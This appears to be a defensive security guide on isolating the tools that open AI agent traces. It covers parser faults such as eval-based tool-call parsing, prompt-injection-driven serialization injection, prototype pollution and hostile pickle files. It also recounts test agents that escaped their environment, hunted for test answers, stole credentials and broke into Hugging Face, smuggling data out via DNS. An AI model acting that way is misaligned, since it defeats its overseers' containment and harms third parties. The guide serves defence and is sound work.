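# Isolating the tools that open untrusted model outputs and reasoning traces

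## Traces, the tools that open them, and what those tools can reach

A trace is the stored record of an AI model's run: the instructions it received, the text it wrote, the tools it used and what those tools returned. Developers read traces to find out why something went wrong, much as programmers read error logs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 attempts at 71 computer-security puzzles by agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to complete a task. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. A pass rate shows only how often an agent failed, while the traces showed why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy detector in 30%.

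Most people cannot read that much text unaided, so they use analysis tools, which are programs that read, store, search, display or summarise traces. The material these tools take in is untrusted because other people and machines wrote it, and some of it may be meant to harm or mislead whoever reads it. Isolating a tool means running it where it can do little damage even if the material is hostile.

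A small research group might receive a compressed archive of 500 logs from another organisation and want to know why the agent runs they record failed. The group knows the sender a little, but it does not know which websites the agents visited, which other agents they exchanged messages with, or who handled the files before they were sent.

### What a trace contains

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents of a log: model inputs, model outputs (including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer), tool responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The table shows an invented trace of this kind, in which an agent had to fill a gap in a spreadsheet.

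| Field | In the example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Add last year's rainfall in Porto to the attached table." | The organisation that ran the agent |
| Reasoning text | "There is no figure for Porto. The weather office may publish one." | The model |
| Tool call | A request to fetch a page from the weather office's site | The model |
| Tool result | The text of that page | Whoever runs the site |
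| Second tool result | "Station data checked, the figure is right." | Another agent |
| Metadata | Model name, start time, score, location of the task's code | The sending organisation's software |
| Attached file | The spreadsheet, as the agent left it | The organisation at first, then the agent |

The right-hand column names an author for each field, but other people can influence what that author writes. The owner of the weather site writes only the tool result, but the model reads that result before writing its next line of reasoning, so a sentence on the page can reappear in the model's own text or influence its next tool call. The sender can also alter any row before sending the file. AISI's *Log Files*, the documentation for logs from its open-source evaluation framework Inspect, states that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". An ordinary log file contains no proof that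 the model it names produced the text in it. The group therefore cannot assume that any field is safe, including the start time and the score.

Inspect writes one log for each task, and a log can hold many samples (separate attempts), so 500 logs may contain thousands of traces. The default `.eval` format is binary and typically takes up an eighth as much space as the plain-text alternative. Inspect keeps images by default and stores large or repeated content once, as attachments that the messages refer to. A program that opens the log has to decompress it, follow the references and decode the media before it can display the full trace.

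### From archive to answer

A trace passes through five stages on its way to the analyst: receiving, parsing, storing, displaying and summarising.

A trace is received when its bytes arrive. The group downloads its archive and unpacks it, but traces don't have to arrive as files. Docent, a trace-analysis service from the research lab Transluce, accepts Inspect logs that a user drags into a web page, as well as runs that a program sends directly. LangSmith and Langfuse start earlier, because developers connect them to an application and they capture its prompts, tool calls and intermediate states, according to *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026).

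Parsing turns the bytes into structured data such as messages, tool calls and scores. A fault in a parser can let the author of a file run code on the reader's machine. Storing then puts the data where people can search it. Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the developer Meridian Labs, analyses thousands of traces in parallel. Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts* shows how Scout copies records from Inspect, LangSmith or a custom format into a single database. After the import, the stranger's records are in the same database as the group's own.

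Inspect's viewer, Inspect View, shows message histories, scores and metadata in a browser. By default, it renders logs with formatted text, coloured terminal output, images, audio and video, according to AISI's *Task Views*.

To summarise a trace, a tool gives it to a language model along with a question. Scout can do this through its scanners, small functions that look for a pattern in each trace. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used an outside model to divide long reasoning traces into labelled phases and summarise them. The 18 participants in the study understood the reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, than they did from the raw text. That is a good reason to use such a tool, but the analyst then reads a second model's account of the trace, which is as untrusted an input for that model as it is for the analyst.

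One program often covers several stages. Sokolov and colleagues built a plugin for JetBrains code editors in which a server on the editor's side receives events from a running agent, deserialises them (rebuilds program objects from stored data) and displays them in a window next to the developer's code. *Transect* (2026), a tool that extends Scout, divides the work into more parts. It separates log import, scanners that only extract information, and scanners that call a language model, and only the last group needs a model provider's key. Where a tool separates its stages matters because of how operating systems grant permissions.

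### Processes, accounts and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. It must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. Each process runs under a user account, which Linux represents by a number. The kernel checks the process's user and group numbers to determine whether to allow a request for a file, as the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* explains. A privilege is something these rules allow the process to do.

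The kernel checks which account a program runs under, not why the program is opening a file. Suppose a researcher in the group, Ana, has a file of passwords that only Ana's account can read. On an ordinary Linux machine, every program Ana starts can read it too, including the log viewer and any program the log viewer starts, because a child process inherits its parent's user and group numbers. It also inherits a copy of the parent's environment, a list of named text values described in the Linux manual's *environ(7)*. Programs commonly look there for their API keys, the passwords that software uses to identify itself to a paid service.

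A sandbox changes this by withholding privileges from a program, whatever the program tries to do. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes an environment that gives an untrusted application only essential permissions and usually bars it from the file system or the network. A log viewer that Ana starts in the normal way runs without these restrictions. AISI's *inspect view*, the reference page for the viewer's command, lists no option that confines the viewer process itself.

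### What a viewer can reach from a project folder

Ana opens a terminal in the project folder and types `inspect view`. By default, the viewer reads `./logs` and its subfolders, and serves its pages at 127.0.0.1 on port 7575. If Ana has unpacked the archive into a subfolder of `./logs`, the same process handles both the stranger's logs and the group's own.

By default, the viewer listens on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines cannot connect to the viewer unless Ana changes the setting. This default is sensible but easy to mistake for isolation. It restricts only incoming connections, so the viewer process can still contact a server on the internet, a colleague's database on the office network, or another service that accepts connections only from Ana's machine.

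Inspect's commands read the keys from a settings file named `.env` in the current folder. The example file in AISI's *Options* holds API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the current folder has no such file, Inspect searches the parent folders. Even if Ana, as a precaution, made a new folder for the foreign logs inside the project and started the viewer there, Inspect would still find the project's `.env` one level up and load its keys.

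Cloud credentials often sit in the same file. AISI's instructions for keeping logs on Amazon S3 put the access key and the secret key in `.env`, next to the log location. For Microsoft Azure, AISI recommends a managed identity, which authenticates the machine without a written key, so there is no written key to steal. A hostile process on that machine could still use the identity while it runs.

Besides the settings file, the tool can reach anything else Ana's account can open, including the project's source code (usually with permission to change it), earlier logs and results, and files in the home folder such as the keys for logging in to other machines. It can also reach other running programs, because Linux uses account numbers to decide which processes may send each other signals, including the signal to stop. Inspect View routinely relies on this when it starts a new viewer on port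 7575, which kills any viewer already there, according to AISI's *Log Viewer*.

All of this is the group's trusted state, meaning the files, credentials, databases and running programs whose secrecy or correctness its work depends on. Very little of it is needed to show a failed run on a screen.

### Four kinds of harm

A hostile trace can cause harm in four ways: code runs, secrets leak, stored results change, or the tool stops working.

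When code runs, the analyst's machine carries out instructions chosen by the author of the trace, even if the parser has no fault. Inspect has a command for retrying evaluations that ended in an error, and a retry runs code that the log names: the task file, the scorers and the solver (the part that drives the model), or a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is an obvious command to use when investigating failed runs, but AISI advises using it only on trusted logs. Viewing a log does not import the files it names. Since a release of 28 October 2026, recorded in AISI's *Changelog* (2026), editing a log, recovering it or recomputing its metrics does not import them either, unless the user explicitly marks the log as trusted. Older installations lack that protection.

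Secrets can leak even when no foreign code runs. Inspect View has a debugging option that adds the values of local variables to error reports. AISI leaves it off by default because those values can include API keys. A malformed trace can easily trigger an error report. An analyst who turns the option on to investigate a strange file and then sends the report to the file's author may send a key with it.

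Altered results are harder to notice. Inspect lets a reviewer correct a score and write it back to the log, and keeps the earlier value with the editor's name and reason. This history helps honest colleagues track one another's changes, but a process that can write to the file can also change the history, which is stored there too. Even without an intrusion, a summarising model can corrupt the stored results if it relies on a false explanation in a trace.

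A crashed tool is usually the mildest outcome for a single analyst in the short term, but it can also bias the analysis. Inspect logs can reach several gigabytes, and a file can exhaust a machine's memory or disk by accident or by design. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that Scout by default catches an error in an individual scan, reports it and carries on, and that the user may then complete the job and ignore the errors. If twelve of the 500 logs break the scanner and the group leaves them out, its explanation of the failures covers only 488 logs, and whoever shaped the twelve has determined which logs are excluded.

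Running code is the most serious of these harms because it generally makes the others possible. Code running under Ana's account can read the keys, rewrite the scores and stop the viewer. But a leak or a false result can also happen without any code running, so a measure that blocks code may do nothing to prevent them.

### The agent's sandbox and the tool's sandbox

Evaluators already use sandboxes, but these usually enclose the agent rather than the tools that read its output. Dubois and colleagues ran a set of security challenges inside a Docker container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, so that the agent could run commands without endangering the computer around it. They then analysed the logs with a separate Python program, whose access the container did not restrict.

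To learn what an agent did, someone has to move data out of its sandbox, and the agent can attack that transfer. Until a release on 15 October 2026, Inspect fetched files from a Docker sandbox by unpacking an archive on the host machine. The agent controlled the archive's contents and could use them to fill the host's disk. In the 28 October release, AISI also tightened the rules on which account reads a sandbox's files. An agent could put a link to a protected file where a log should be, and a collecting program with greater privileges could follow it. Both attacks exploit the program that fetches the files, so the agent doesn't have to leave its sandbox.

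Even if the organisation that sent the 500 logs contained all its agents perfectly, that protected only its own machines while the agents ran. Ana's group opens the logs later, on other machines and under Ana's account, so it needs a separate boundary around the program that opens them. Some evaluators already have the means to build one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its Scout scans in Kubernetes pods (groups of containers that a cluster manages), on the same infrastructure as the evaluations, according to its *Running Scout Scans*. How much protection this gives depends on which credentials and network connections the pods receive.

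## How reading a trace can run code or corrupt a program

The program that opens a trace needs its own boundary largely because of parsing. A parser should only turn bytes into data. In the faults described here, parsers also let text from outside determine which code ran, which objects a program built or where it sent its data. Developers have fixed most of these faults, but the same mechanisms keep appearing in new places, and no single defence stops them all.

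### Model text evaluated as code

A model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed form, which a program then converts into a function name and arguments. Xinference, open-source software for running models on one's own server, did this for Meta's Llama 3 models with `eval`, a Python function that evaluates a string as Python code. `eval` returned a dictionary if the model wrote one, such as `{"city": "Porto"}`, but it also started another program if the model wrote an expression that did so.

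An attacker could exploit this without controlling the model, just by writing a prompt that led it to produce the expression. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, traces the path from a chat request that offers the model tools, through the model's reply, to the parser that evaluates the reply. Hatagale (2026) points out in *CVE-2026-61539* that the server accepts such requests without a password in a default installation. The fault is rated 10 out of 10 for severity.

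Xinference's programmers gave `eval` two empty dictionaries in place of the program's own variables, apparently to leave the evaluated code with nothing to call. The code could still call Python's built-in functions, including the one that imports other modules, because Python automatically adds them to an empty dictionary of this kind. Version 2.7.0 replaced `eval` with parsers that accept only literal values, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries.

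vLLM, another program for serving models, had the same fault in its parser for the Qwen3-Coder model. There `eval` ran only when a tool's parameter had no recognised type, according to OSV's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2026), from a database of faults in open-source packages. Ordinary tests can easily miss a fallback like that, because well-formed tool calls never reach it. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

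An analysis tool that recovers tool calls from the raw text in a trace needs the same kind of parser as Xinference and vLLM, even though those programs serve models rather than display logs. The text it parses may come from any model, run by any organisation.

### Data mistaken for a program object

LangChain is a library for building applications on language models. It saves its objects as JSON, a text format for nested lists and named values, and marks each saved object with the key `lc`. When LangChain loads the file, it looks for that key and rebuilds the object. An ordinary dictionary can also contain an `lc` key, but the saving functions failed to mark such dictionaries as plain data.

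The most common attack route was through the extra fields that a model's reply can carry besides its text, according to GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). An attacker could influence these fields through prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, a web page could lead a model to put a dictionary with an `lc` key into one of these fields. Nothing happens when the application saves the reply, but when a program later reloads it, LangChain treats the dictionary as one of its own objects.

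One kind of LangChain object is a placeholder for a secret. By default, LangChain replaced the placeholder on loading with the value of the environment variable that the placeholder named. The reloaded record could contain an API key where the attacker's dictionary had been. Anything that displayed, exported or forwarded the record could leak the key, even though no foreign code had run. An attacker could also make LangChain build other objects, but only from classes in its own packages. Some of those classes open files or network connections when instantiated.

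Even an application that loaded only files it had written was vulnerable, because it had copied the attacker's dictionary into them. GCVE lists twelve affected uses, and at least two of them are trace analysis, namely loading chat messages from LangSmith runs and running an evaluator over untrusted runs.

In December 2025, LangChain fixed the saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. It also restricted the loader, which now rebuilds only classes on an approved list, reads no secrets from the environment unless the programmer asks for them, and blocks a type of text template that can run Python. The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same fault, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records, and LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8.

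LangGraph, a related framework, saves the state of running agents. It normally used msgpack, a compact binary format, but if the text contained an invalid Unicode character, msgpack failed and LangGraph switched to a JSON mode. JSON itself can't run code, but the loader for this mode could rebuild custom objects and, according to Docker's *CVE-2025-64439*, call any function named in the record. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package restricted the loader to an approved list and deprecated saving in the JSON mode.

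### Field names that change the program

One Langfuse server can hold traces from many separate projects. Applications can send it traces in the OpenTelemetry format, a common standard for recording what programs do. OpenTelemetry writes structured data as flat, dotted names, so `gen_ai.prompt.0.role` means the role of message 0 in the prompt. A background process, the Langfuse worker, splits each name at the dots and builds nested objects from the parts.

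Langfuse is written in JavaScript, where nearly all objects inherit from one shared object, the prototype. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks for it on the prototype. A program can also access the prototype itself through a reserved property name. Langfuse's code followed every part of a dotted name without checking it, so when a name included the reserved word, the code wrote the sender's value to a property of the prototype instead of the new object. Every object in the process without its own property of that name then appeared to have one.

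Silaghi (2026), in *Traces of RCE*, showed how one sender could use this to expose other people's private traces:

1. The attacker, who holds an API key for any project on the server, sends a trace. One attribute name leads to the prototype and ends in `public`, and its value is true.
2. The worker expands the name and sets `public` to true on the shared prototype. The setting stays there until the process restarts.
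3. A user in another project sends an ordinary private trace, which has no `public` field.
4. The worker checks whether the trace is public. Its code uses the trace's own setting if there is one and otherwise falls back to false. JavaScript finds the inherited value, true, so the fallback never applies.
5. The worker stores the trace as public, and Langfuse shows it to visitors who have not logged in.

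A visitor still needed the project and trace identifiers to request a trace, and Silaghi's test script already had them. A trace that explicitly set `public` to false was safe, because JavaScript looks at the prototype only when an object lacks the property. But the attack worked on a default installation with a single worker, and the victims did nothing unusual.

Code execution also depended on an administrator having turned on metric publishing to Amazon's CloudWatch service. With publishing on, the worker regularly used Amazon's software library to look up its credentials. The library accepts a setting that names a command for fetching them. An attacker could put that setting on the prototype, and the library would run the command under the worker's account.

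Silaghi also ran code without CloudWatch, through email notifications, but this depended on timing. A logged-in project member started many notification jobs, then sent the hostile trace while the jobs were waiting for the database. The mail library then read its settings from the prototype and started a program of the attacker's choice. If the trace arrived too early, the extra properties broke the database code before any job reached the email step.

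Silaghi found the fault in version 3.167.4 on 10 April 2026 and reported it the next day. Version 3.168.0 contains the fix. The worker now rejects any name that contains `__proto__`, `constructor` or `prototype`, and it does not follow inherited properties. As part of the fix, Langfuse's developers also began checking the code that later uses such data, so that it would hold the data in objects with no prototype.

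An attacker can get around a guard that blocks only some of the reserved words. The LangSmith software kit for JavaScript had a guard against prototype pollution, but it blocked only `__proto__`, and a path through `constructor` still reached the prototype, according to Corgea's *LangSmith Client SDKs has Prototype Pollution in langsmith-sdk via Incomplete `__proto__` Guard*. The fault was in the function that developers use to remove secrets from traces before storing them. The function worked on a copy of the data, but the copy inherited from the same prototype as the program's other objects. Version 0.5.18 blocks all three reserved words.

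### Metadata taken as configuration

When one service calls another, it can send tracing information in the request's headers, which are named lines that precede the content, so that both services record their work in the same trace. One header that LangSmith's software kit read, `baggage`, could list replicas, which are additional places to send a copy of the record, each with its own address and API key.

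The kit accepted that list from anyone, so an outsider could send a request that named their own server as a replica. When the service finished its work, the kit sent that server the full record, including the model's inputs and outputs, as OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026) describes. The outsider could also name a service on the organisation's internal network that they could not contact directly. The fault affected services that applied the kit's tracing functions to untrusted requests. LangSmith fixed it in version 0.6.3 for Python and 0.4.6 for JavaScript by keeping only listed safe fields from the header and discarding addresses and credentials.

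This parser read the header correctly. The address was valid and in the right field, so a format check would have passed it. The mistake was letting a stranger set that field. Inspect's retry command carries the same risk because it runs the task file named in a log from an outside source.

### Pickle files that travel with traces

Researchers who study a model's internals often save its activations, the numbers it computed while it ran. An archive of 500 logs may therefore include files of tensors (arrays of numbers), and many of these files use Python's pickle format.

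A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it. Loading the file therefore calls whatever functions its author named, which can include ones that start other programs. People have known about this risk since at least 2011, according to *SafePickle* (2026), and the format is still common. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, saves and loads tensors with pickle by default, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains.

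Since version 2.6, PyTorch's load function has used a restricted mode, `weights_only`, unless the caller supplies a different pickle module. This mode calls only functions on an approved list, which is a large improvement, but it has failed. In April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reported that a file could run code even in this mode. In 2026, another fault let a hostile file corrupt the program's memory in the same mode.

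Users also turn the mode off. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites an earlier test in which the mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions outside the list. Some popular libraries tell their users to disable it.

Scanners examine a pickle file before anyone loads it. Pradhan and colleagues hid hostile instructions in 3,000 model files in three ways, then tested four scanners and the restricted mode on those files and 3,000 ordinary ones.

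| Tool | How it judges a file | Hostile files flagged | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Flags functions that are not on an approved list | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| `weights_only` | Refuses to load functions that are not on an approved list | 2,039 | 54 |
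| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan's lack of false alarms on ordinary files is weak evidence that they are accurate, because Pradhan and colleagues counted a file as ordinary only if Hugging Face's scanners, which include versions of the same two tools, had passed it. Trail of Bits introduced Fickling's scanner for AI files in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). Fickling caught every malicious file but also flagged 94% of the ordinary ones, so its warnings barely distinguish between them. ModelTracer did well, but it has to load a file to judge it, so it needs its own sandbox.

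All 961 hostile files that got past `weights_only` used the same method, which required the victim to first install a package that replaced a standard Python class on PyTorch's approved list. Installing that package already puts the attacker's code on the machine, so these failures have more to do with the danger of installing packages than with the loader. `weights_only` caught all 2,000 files that used the other two methods.

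The more basic reason that lists of dangerous functions fail is that Python and its libraries offer too many ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that wrote to disk through a library missing from the scanner's list, and another that reached a forbidden function through a module the scanner allowed. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 functions that an attacker could use, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner in their test. They also counted 22 ways that five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

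Safetensors avoids the problem by storing tensors as plain numbers with a short JSON description and no executable instructions. Hugging Face created it so that people could share models without the risk of running code, and it moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026). The group with the 500 logs could ask the sender for activations in this format. If the group converted the pickle files itself, it would still face the risk, because a converter has to load them first.

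### Memory errors in native libraries

Programs written in C or C++ manage memory themselves. If a file declares that it holds 100 numbers but contains 200, a program that doesn't check the count may reserve space for 100 and write all 200, overwriting whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who controls the extra values can sometimes change what the program does next. Many of the libraries that decompress files, decode images and handle tensors use these languages, including some that Python programs call without their users noticing.

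The 2026 fault in PyTorch's restricted mode was of this kind. The loader did not check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data in it, and it applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to objects of other types. The approved list of functions did not prevent this, because a hostile file could corrupt the program without calling a forbidden function. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) warns that this corruption might let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed the fault in version 2.10.0.

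### Inputs that exhaust the machine

A hostile file can also stop a program by making it do too much work. One example is a decompression bomb, a small file that expands enormously. The usual compression method in ZIP archives can shrink repeated data by a factor of about 1,000, so a 10-megabyte file can expand to 10 gigabytes. The archive lists the size of its contents, but an attacker can falsify that number, so a careful program counts the bytes as it decompresses them and stops at a limit. Choosing that limit is difficult for traces because legitimate logs can also reach several gigabytes.

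Deeply nested data can crash a parser even when the file is small and uncompressed. Lists nested 100,000 levels deep take up only 200 kilobytes of brackets. Many parsers call themselves once for each level, and each unfinished call uses part of the stack, a region of memory with a fixed size. When the stack runs out, the program stops with an error or crashes. Python's parser for literal values, one of the safe replacements for `eval`, can crash this way.

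The parser's search patterns can cause a similar problem. vLLM recognised one style of tool call with a regular expression, a compact pattern for finding text. The pattern contained repetitions inside repetitions, so the program could divide the same text in a huge number of ways. It might try them all when the text almost matched. According to AVID's *vLLM has a Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS, Exponential Complexity) Vulnerability*, this could make the server very slow or unavailable in versions from 0.6.4 until 0.9.0.

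Fixed limits help against all of these. PostHog (2026), which makes software for monitoring applications, now truncates log attributes after 10,000 values, or sooner if they nest more than 20 levels deep or a single object has more than 1,000 entries. It marks each cut with the word "Truncated" so readers know the record is incomplete. The same release fixed an error that is worse for analysts than a marked cut, in which whole logs were silently dropped when an attribute held an unusual value, such as a very large integer or half an emoji.

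### Two parsers that read one record differently

A tool may check a record with one parser and use it with another. If the two disagree about what the record contains, the check is worthless. JSON allows this even in a very short record:

`{"sample": 17, "score": 0, "score": 1}`

The JSON standard advises against repeating a name but does not forbid it. The standard parsers in Python and JavaScript keep the last value and read a score of 1. Some other parsers keep the first value and read 0, and some reject the record. If the group's import program keeps the first value and its viewer keeps the last, the database lists sample 17 as a failure and the screen shows a success. If the repeated field told a loader whether to treat the record as text or rebuild it as an object, a checker could approve the record as text and the loader could still rebuild it as an object.

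Pickle scanners can miss files that PyTorch will still load. PyTorch's files are ZIP archives, which store a checksum for each file inside them to reveal accidental damage. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports that PickleScan stopped with an error when a checksum was wrong, while PyTorch ignored the checksum and loaded the file. An attacker could therefore disable the scan by deliberately corrupting a checksum. PickleScan also chose its scanning method from the file's name, whereas PyTorch looks at the contents, so renaming a file could hide it from the scan. PickleScan fixed both faults in version 0.0.31. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, advises removing any file whose scan fails. This is sound advice for any checker, since an error leaves the file unexamined.

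The more general fix is to parse the original only once. The program that checks a record can write a new copy from the values it parsed, and every later program can read that copy. In the example, the new record would contain only one score. It might be the wrong score, but every program would use the same one.

### What the usual remedies would have stopped

Developers commonly propose three remedies. A schema check compares a record with a description of the fields and types it may contain. A data-only format cannot express instructions or program objects. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Python or JavaScript, prevents ordinary code from writing outside the memory it has reserved.

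| Fault | Schema check | Data-only format and loader | Memory-safe language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinference's `eval` | No, it would come too late | Yes | No |
| LangChain's `lc` key | Only if it covered free-form metadata | Yes | No |
| Langfuse's attribute names | Yes, if it checked names before expanding them | No | No |
| LangSmith's header | Yes, with a list of permitted fields | No | No |
| Code in a pickle file | No | Yes | No |
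| PyTorch's memory corruption | Partly, by comparing sizes | Partly | Yes |
| Bombs and deep nesting | No, limits must apply during parsing | No | No |
| Repeated names in JSON | No, unless the parser rejects them | No | No |

The most effective protection against code execution is a data-only format read by a data-only loader. Both are necessary because a loader can still turn stored data back into objects, as the LangChain and LangGraph loaders did with JSON.

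Schema checks work best when the exact fields a tool needs are known. Traces are harder to check because their metadata and tool arguments are free-form, and an analyst may be looking for the very strange value that a strict schema would reject. A check also has to run before the dangerous step. Checking the dictionary that `eval` returned would not have protected Xinference, because the attacker's code would already have run.

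Memory-safe languages would have prevented only one fault in the table. Most of the others occurred in Python or JavaScript, which are already memory-safe. But the fault they would have prevented can be among the hardest for a user to notice, because a corrupted image or tensor file may look like an ordinary damaged file.

The three remedies don't change the text inside a trace. It can still contain markup that acts on a browser or terminal, or instructions aimed at a model that summarises it.

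### Why a correct parser cannot be assumed

Updating these tools is necessary, but a fix has often left a related fault behind. After LangGraph's 2025 repair, Check Point Research's *From SQLi to RCE* reported that LangGraph's msgpack loader could also rebuild unsafe objects. An attacker who could insert records through a separate database fault could use the loader to run code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package* lists a further case of unsafe JSON loading, which requires an attacker to alter the stored records. Xinference removed `eval` in version 2.7.0, but up to 2.11.0 it still ran any code that came with a model it loaded and gave users no setting to prevent this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-76841* (2026).

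Public advisories cover only the faults that someone found and reported, so they don't show how common such faults are. They also don't show that attackers use these faults. OpenCVE recorded no known exploitation of the `eval` fault in August 2026, and researchers demonstrated most of the others in their own tests. An analyst who opens logs from a friendly organisation may never encounter a malicious log.

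Still, the analyst has no good way to tell a correct parser from one whose fault nobody has reported. A user who installed Langfuse 3.167.4 before 10 April 2026 would have found no warning of Silaghi's attack in any published advisory. A trace tool also contains many parsers, for data such as archives, JSON, images and tensors, and most come from libraries that its developers did not write. A fault in any one of them may be enough for an attack. Finding faults is also getting easier. Hatagale notes that Tencent's Xuanwu Lab found the `eval` fault with an automated discovery engine. Attackers can build such engines too.

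Ana's group can find out which files, keys and network connections its log viewer's process can reach, and remove access to the ones it does not need. This is much faster than inspecting the viewer's code, which could take months and still miss a serious fault. The restrictions hold even when the parser fails in a way nobody expected.

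## Which privileges each part of the tool needs

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a program that does much the same job as Ana's log viewer. When someone uploads a dataset to the site, a worker (a separate process that handles one task) opens the file and returns its first rows as a preview. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well two of its models could attack software. They escaped the test environment through a server that supplied software packages and went looking for the answers to the test. On the way, they found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, which let them upload their own datasets.

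According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 workers. In less than 13 hours, they went from the first worker to administrator-level access in several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. At each step they used permissions the worker had, almost none of which are needed by a program that previews a few rows of data.

### How access spread at Hugging Face

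The worker could read local files. HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, lets a file store its data in a second file and hold only the path to it. On 11 July, an agent uploaded an HDF5 file whose path led to where Linux lists a process's own environment variables. Three minutes later, a worker followed the path and returned its environment variables, including production credentials, as if they were the dataset's contents.

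No foreign code had run by then, and none ran for another eleven hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described both faults behind the attack as ways to run code. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later, and a summary of it by the security firm Elastic describes the HDF5 fault as one that disclosed files. The worker could not have followed the path if it had been able to open only the dataset it was given, and the leak would have been of little use to the attacker if the worker's environment had held no credentials.

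A different HDF5 file made a worker return a piece of its own memory. File permissions can't prevent that, because a process can always read its own memory. The remedy is to keep everything except the file being opened out of the worker's memory.

The worker could also evaluate templates, which are texts with placeholders that a program fills in by computing an expression. An agent put an expression in a dataset's metadata that made the worker run an operating-system command. A ban on starting other programs would have blocked that command. But the programmer Willison (2026) shows in a summary of the attack that the same fault also allowed Python code to run inside the worker, which the ban would not have stopped. Previewing data doesn't require a general template evaluator, so the surest fix was to leave it out.

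The agents' code next downloaded a control script, which fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results there. A rule that blocked unfamiliar websites might have missed this, because the traffic went to the company's own site. Without a network connection, the worker could not have fetched the script.

The script also collected temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each machine an identity. The agents had earlier tried to reach this service by naming its address in a dataset, and Elastic reports that a list of approved addresses stopped them. That list restricted only the addresses a dataset could name, so code running in the worker could still contact the service directly. A network limit therefore has to be enforced outside the process it restricts, where a compromised process can't bypass it.

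Finally, the workers had an identity in Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters. The agents used one worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that controls access to the clusters, and then listed about 54 places they could connect to. If the worker had had no Kubernetes identity, the agents would have had no token to use. By another route, they gained full control of the machine underneath a worker. An agent with a machine's temporary credentials could look up that machine and its own worker, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets.

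Any one of these limits alone might not have ended the attack. When the approved list blocked the metadata service, the agents turned to local files, where they found credentials that worked from outside the worker. The limits have to apply together so that an attacker who gets past one still finds nothing useful.

### The least a trace parser needs

A trace parser needs only four things to do its job.

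The first privilege the worker needs is read access to one log. A broker, a small trusted program that starts the worker and checks its output, can open the log and pass the worker the open file instead of its path. The worker can then read that log without permission to open any others. The worker should get a file rather than a stream because a parser has to jump around in a ZIP archive, which lists its contents at the end.

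It also needs a pipe, a one-way channel between two processes, to send its results to the broker. It needs memory and processor time, both with fixed limits so that a decompression bomb kills one worker and leaves Ana's machine running. The parser also has to read its own code and libraries, so the sandbox should contain a read-only copy of them and nothing else.

Everything else can go, though developers will find reasons to keep some of it.

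**Network access.** A parser should record the image links in a trace without downloading the images, because even a narrow connection can carry data out. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a case from early 2026 in which ChatGPT's sandbox blocked web requests but allowed DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into addresses. Researchers hid data in the names they looked up, and whoever ran the matching name server could read the data and send commands back through DNS. OpenAI fixed the fault in February.

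Access that only allows fetching web pages isn't safe either. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public records, the agents could at first load web addresses but not submit anything. They got around this mostly by creating almost a million links on a link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The investigators also found that the agents sent data out through DNS.

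**Credentials.** If the logs are on Amazon S3, the program that receives the files needs a key to fetch them. The parser starts after they have arrived, so it doesn't need one.

**The inherited environment.** The broker should start the worker with an empty environment, or with a few fixed values such as the language setting.

**Child processes.** Some parsers start a separate program to decode video. That program can have its own worker, with its own single input.

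**Lasting storage.** A parser that can write to disk can leave behind a file that affects the next worker. If the parser needs scratch space for decompression, the broker can provide a temporary folder that counts towards the memory limit and is deleted when the worker exits.

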